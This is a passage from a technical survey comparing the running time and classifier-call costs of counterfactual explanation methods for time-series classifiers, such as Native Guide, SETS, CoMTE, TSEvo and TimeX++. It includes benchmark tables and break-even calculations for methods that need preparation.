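Schlegel and Seidl state that human evaluation has confirmed that Glacier and Time-CF produce more realistic results, but they do not say who took part or what they had to do. They also write that user studies are still needed to find out whether clinicians, for example, consider such explanations useful. They suspect that people may prefer one slightly larger change in a single place to many tiny ones spread over the series. The contiguity scores, the segment penalties in Multi-SpaCE and Native Guide's single window are all based on that preference.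 Researchers could easily test it by showing people pairs of valid counterfactuals for the same series, such as wCF's zigzag and Native Guide's smooth peak on GunPoint, and asking them to predict how the classifier will label the next series.

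## Running time and number of classifier calls

Some methods need preparation once per dataset, such as mining shapelets or training an autoencoder, a generator or a policy. Every method then spends time on each explanation. If the preparation takes $F$ seconds and each explanation takes $c$ seconds, the total for $n$ explanations is

$$\text{total time} = F + n\,c$$

Published timings often report only $c$, which makes methods with a large $F$ look faster than they are. Native Guide needs almost no preparation. It uses the classifier's label for every training series, which takes 50 calls on GunPoint and 8,926 on ElectricDevices.

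### Measured seconds per explanation

Kan and colleagues ran their benchmark on a server with two AMD EPYC 7763 processors, an NVIDIA RTX A5000 graphics card and 256 GB of memory. The table gives their average seconds per explanation with the fully convolutional network, for eight of the 13 multivariate datasets. A time-out means that the method took more than an hour on each of ten series in a row, so they stopped running it on that dataset.

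| Dataset | Channels × steps | Nearest unlike neighbour | SETS | CoMTE | TSEvo | wCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libras | 2 × 45 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 5.2 | 98 | 3.9 |
| Epilepsy | 3 × 207 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 128 | 153 |
| UWaveGestureLibrary | 3 × 315 | 0.00 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 118 | 1,171 |
| NATOPS | 24 × 51 | 0.02 | time-out | 9.1 | 147 | 595 |
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 9 × 144 | 0.01 | 9.3 | 30 | 294 | time-out |
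| Cricket | 6 × 1,197 | 0.02 | 28 | 11 | 357 | time-out |
| Heartbeat | 61 × 405 | 0.22 | time-out | 23 | 1,009 | time-out |
| EigenWorms | 6 × about 18,000 | 0.34 | 128 | 69 | time-out | time-out |

The SETS column excludes shapelet mining time because the user can limit it and mining happens only once per dataset. Native Guide is missing because its software handles only univariate series. On the univariate datasets, it was among the fastest methods, though slower than returning the nearest neighbour unchanged.

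Because wCF and TSEvo are slow, Kan and colleagues explained at most 160 series per dataset with them. TSEvo took 98 seconds per series on Libras, whose series are about as large as the 96-value series in ElectricDevices. At that speed, explaining all 7,711 ElectricDevices test series would take nearly nine days. They chose 160 because Native Guide's average scores on ElectricDevices stopped changing at that sample size. That doesn't show that 160 is enough for TSEvo or wCF, whose results may vary more between inputs.

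### Why wCF was so slow

Kan and colleagues used the TSInterpret package for every method except wCF, which they took from the code for Native Guide. If that code matches what Delaney and colleagues report, it uses Nelder-Mead instead of gradients, so the wCF column is weak evidence of how fast the Wachter method runs with gradient descent.

A gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many values the series has. Nelder-Mead needs 91 classifier calls to score its starting candidates for a Libras series and 1,297 for an ArticularyWordRecognition series, and a typical move then replaces only one candidate.

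The measured times fit this account. A NATOPS series has about 14 times as many values as a Libras series, and wCF took about 150 times as long on NATOPS. It finished on all seven datasets with up to 1,224 values per series and timed out on all six with 1,296 or more. Size isn't the only influence. wCF took 22 seconds on PenDigits, which has just 16 values per series, and its standard deviation on NATOPS (845 seconds) was larger than its mean.

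### A gradient method and a trained generator

A method that uses gradients isn't necessarily fast either. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) introduces TimeX++, which trains a generator network in advance and then produces each counterfactual in one forward pass. TimeX++ is not an extension of TimeX, the method that uses class averages. The paper compares its running time with four other methods, including M-CELS, which follows the classifier's gradient. The times are in seconds for a whole split of the data, not for one explanation, and they exclude the training of TimeX++.

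| Method | FreqShapes | LowVar | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 42 | 65 | 23 |
| AB-CF | 39 | 38 | 33 |
| M-CELS | 4,271 | 5,411 | 1,887 |
| CONFETTI | 6,628 | 8,397 | 4,520 |
| TimeX++, after training | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

M-CELS took 80 to 100 times as long as CoMTE. It runs up to 1,000 optimisation steps for every input, whereas CoMTE and AB-CF only need to find a few channels or segments to copy. Part of the gap may come from the software, since each input has its own mask and a graphics card could optimise many masks at once.

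In the server benchmark, CONFETTI was 130 to 200 times slower than CoMTE, but in the CONFETTI paper's own tests with a fully convolutional network it was faster, taking about 200 seconds against CoMTE's 341. Those tests used a laptop, different datasets and a CoMTE limited to one distractor, so a ranking by running time can reverse when the settings change. In the same tests, SETS was about four times as fast as CoMTE and TSEvo about 25 times as slow, which agrees better with the server benchmark.

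In CONFETTI's tests, searching without the network's activation map took 36% longer on the fully convolutional network and 27% longer on the residual network. The search took longer because it started from a window covering half the series instead of a short one.

### Counting calls instead of seconds

Running time depends on the hardware and the code, while the number of classifier calls depends mainly on the algorithm. The number of calls matters most when the classifier is slow or a remote service charges for each query. The table is derived from the published steps of each method, for a series with $N$ channels and $T$ time steps.

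| Method | Calls per explanation | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Native Guide, activation map | at most about $T$ | one per window length |
| AB-CF | at most about 20 | ten to rank the segments, up to ten to test copies |
| CoMTE, greedy search | at most $N(N+1)/2$ per distractor | every remaining channel, in every round |
| Info-CELS, M-CELS | up to 1,000, each with a backward pass | one per optimisation step |
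| CFWoT, default settings | up to 10,000 | 100 episodes of up to 100 edits |
| Multi-SpaCE | about 10,000 | 100 candidates in each of 100 generations |
| Policy learning | 1, after 50,000 in training | one to check the result |

Native Guide usually makes fewer classifier calls than its upper limit. In the ElectricDevices example described earlier, it stopped at a window of eight steps and so needed about eight of a possible 96 calls. TSInterpret stops the window at 500 steps by default, which limits the number of calls but removes the guarantee of a valid result on longer series. Kan and colleagues therefore raised the limit to the full series length.

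Multi-SpaCE, Refoyo and Luengo's search method, can need more than 10,000 classifier calls. Each time the search has to restart with fuller masks, the failed start adds 5,000 calls, so four failed starts followed by a full run of 10,000 come to 30,000. Every candidate also passes through the autoencoder, so each one takes longer to evaluate than a single classifier call.

The same number of calls can take very different amounts of time. A graphics card can classify the 100 candidates of a Multi-SpaCE generation in one batch, so 10,000 evaluations take 100 batches. A remote service that accepts one series at a time and answers in 50 milliseconds would need more than eight minutes for the same search. Native Guide's eight calls to that service would take less than half a second.

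### When preparation pays off

A method with preparation overtakes one without it when the time saved on each explanation adds up to the preparation time. If the prepared method needs $c_1$ seconds per explanation and the other needs $c_2$, the break-even number is

$$n^{*} = \frac{F}{c_2 - c_1}$$

SETS and CoMTE on Epilepsy make a simple case. SETS takes 1.89 seconds per explanation and CoMTE 5.45, a saving of 3.56 seconds. Suppose the mining takes four hours (14,400 seconds), as long as Bahri and colleagues allowed for their solar flare data. Then

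$$n^{*} = \frac{14{,}400}{3.56} \approx 4{,}045$$

so SETS saves time only after about 4,000 explanations. Against TSEvo, which takes 127.5 seconds, it breaks even after 115. A shorter mining time would lower both numbers, but probably at the cost of worse shapelets.

The same formula works for classifier calls. The policy method of Li and colleagues evaluates 50,000 candidates during training, as many as Multi-SpaCE evaluates for five explanations, so from the sixth explanation on, the policy needs fewer calls in total. Compared with a Native Guide that needs eight calls per explanation, the policy needs fewer calls in total only after about 7,100 explanations. The published algorithm also classifies the original series at every training step, which doubles the number of training calls, but software can avoid this by storing those labels, because the training series don't change.

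Li and colleagues timed the policy on the same hardware as Info-CELS, Glacier, the Wachter method and TimeX, and found the same pattern. The policy was slower on Coffee, ECG200 and GunPoint, which have between 28 and 150 test series, because training took most of its time. On medium-sized datasets it was competitive and often faster. It had the lowest total time on the largest datasets, such as FordA, Wafer and FreezerRegularTrain, which have 1,320 to 2,850 test series. The policy therefore probably breaks even with these four methods somewhere between 150 and 1,300 explanations.

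This comparison favours the policy in two ways. The total includes the policy's training but apparently not the training of the four autoencoders per dataset. All four competitors also run an optimisation for each input, whereas Native Guide or AB-CF would have been much harder to beat because they need so few calls.

The choice of competitor matters just as much for TimeX++. According to *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, training takes about 3 to 15 minutes per fold for the version that scores the importance of time steps. The counterfactual version takes a multiple of that time, and the multiple depends on the number of classes. If the multiple is two and the base time is 15 minutes, $F$ is 1,800 seconds. On Epilepsy, TimeX++ then overtakes M-CELS within the first split but needs 79 splits to overtake CoMTE.

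### How cost grows with length and channels

Longer series make each classifier call slower, and some methods also need more calls. Native Guide may have to test up to $T$ windows, and Nelder-Mead starts with $NT+1$ candidates. The soft-DTW method needs no extra calls, but its alignments take longer.

Among the copying methods, extra channels enlarge SETS's search much more than CoMTE's. CoMTE's greedy search needs at most 6 calls per distractor with three channels and 300 with 24. With the 839 channels of the supercomputer data it could need about 352,000, which helps explain why Ates and colleagues try hill climbing first. The number of channel combinations that SETS may have to try roughly doubles with each extra channel, from 511 for nine channels to almost 17 million for 24. This is probably why SETS finished on ArticularyWordRecognition but timed out on NATOPS, although the two have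 almost the same number of values per series.

TSEvo's running time grows much more slowly with the size of the series. Kan and colleagues measured 86 seconds on PenDigits and 1,009 on Heartbeat, about 12 times as long for a series with about 1,500 times as many values. An evolutionary search runs for a fixed number of generations, so a larger series mostly makes each generation slower. However, Multi-SpaCE tests about 10,000 masks whether the mask has 150 entries or 1,296, so it explores a much smaller share of the possible masks on larger series, and the added difficulty may lead to worse counterfactuals instead of a longer running time.
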